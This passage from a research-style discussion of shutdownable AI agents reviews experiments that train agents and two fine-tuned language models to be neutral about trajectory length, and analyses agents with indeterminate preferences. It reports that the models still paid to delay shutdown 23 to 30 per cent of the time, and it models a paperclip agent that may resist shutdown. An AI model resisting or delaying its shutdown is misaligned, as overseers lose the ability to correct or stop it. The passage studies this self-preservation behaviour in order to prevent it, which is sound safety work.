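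In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks, which they trained on 976 grids and tested on 200 grids with new designs. They measured how random the agents' choice of length was, on a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time in every grid would score about 0.75. The trained agents also collected 11 and 18 per cent larger shares of the coins available at their chosen length than agents with an ordinary reward.

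In a later version of the paper, the team fine-tuned two language models on 2,048 written choices between short and long trajectories. They then tested the models on 500 choices of a new kind, in which a model could make longer trajectories more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This trade always raised the expected score, so a model that maximised expected score would accept it and a neutral one would refuse.

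| Model | Probability of choosing the long trajectory | Mean probability of paying to delay shutdown | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.995 | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 0.789 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after | 0.502 | 0.227 | 0.000 |

After training, the models chose between lengths almost exactly at random, and some of the effect carried over to choices they had not trained on. But Neutrality requires that the probability of sacrificing score to influence shutdown be zero, and for these models it was still 23 to 30 per cent. If developers made a model always take its most likely option, it would almost never make this sacrifice, but it would also stop choosing at random between lengths, and so would no longer satisfy POST as Thornley defines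 it. The Llama model also avoided influencing shutdown when doing so would not have lowered its score, or would even have raised it at every length, which looks more like a general reluctance to influence shutdown than neutrality about it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a different design, in which the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and the person sends it a shutdown instruction along with information about those preferences. In such a design, gaps in the person's preferences matter as well as gaps in the machine's.

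### If the ranking is indeterminate

Suppose an artificial agent has an indeterminate ranking rather than one with gaps. It follows from the definitions that the completeness premise of each theorem is true on every sharpening of the ranking, but no particular utility function is definitely the agent's.

Thornley's objection to the complete class theorem would not apply to such an agent, because we can plot its policies as points at each weight. But the theorem would support only those predictions that hold for every admissible utility function. The agent may still follow a dominated strategy if it only avoids definite mistakes.

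For Thornley's design, the difference affects whether the agent allows shutdown. Suppose the paperclip agent also values surviving to the later shutdown at v paperclips, where v is unsettled between −5 and 5. Allowing shutdown is then worth 1.2 + 0.1v, and resisting is worth 1.8 + 0.9v. Resisting is better whenever v is above −0.75, so the agent does not definitely prefer to allow shutdown, whereas a neutral agent does.

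This agent could pass a test of random choice between lengths. It has no definite preference between three paperclips with late shutdown and either one or two with early shutdown, so it might pick at random in both cases. On Thornley's behavioural definition, that pattern counts as a gap. He can use "preference" as a technical term, and Dorr and colleagues' arguments about the ordinary word don't apply to that usage. But the premise about costly shifts is much less plausible for someone whose ranking is merely unsettled than for someone who doesn't care which prospect they get, for whom it is plausible.

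Developers would therefore need evidence that the gaps are real, and two kinds of test could provide it. The first makes the short trajectory much better. An agent with an unsettled v would definitely prefer nine paperclips with early shutdown to three with late shutdown, while an agent that satisfies POST would still choose at random. The second keeps the loss from resisting at one paperclip and varies how much probability resisting shifts to late shutdown. If it shifts 20 per cent of the probability, resisting is better only when v is above 3, but if it shifts 80 per cent, resisting is better over more than half of v's range. A neutral agent would not resist in either case, while an agent with an unsettled ranking might resist more often as the shift grew.
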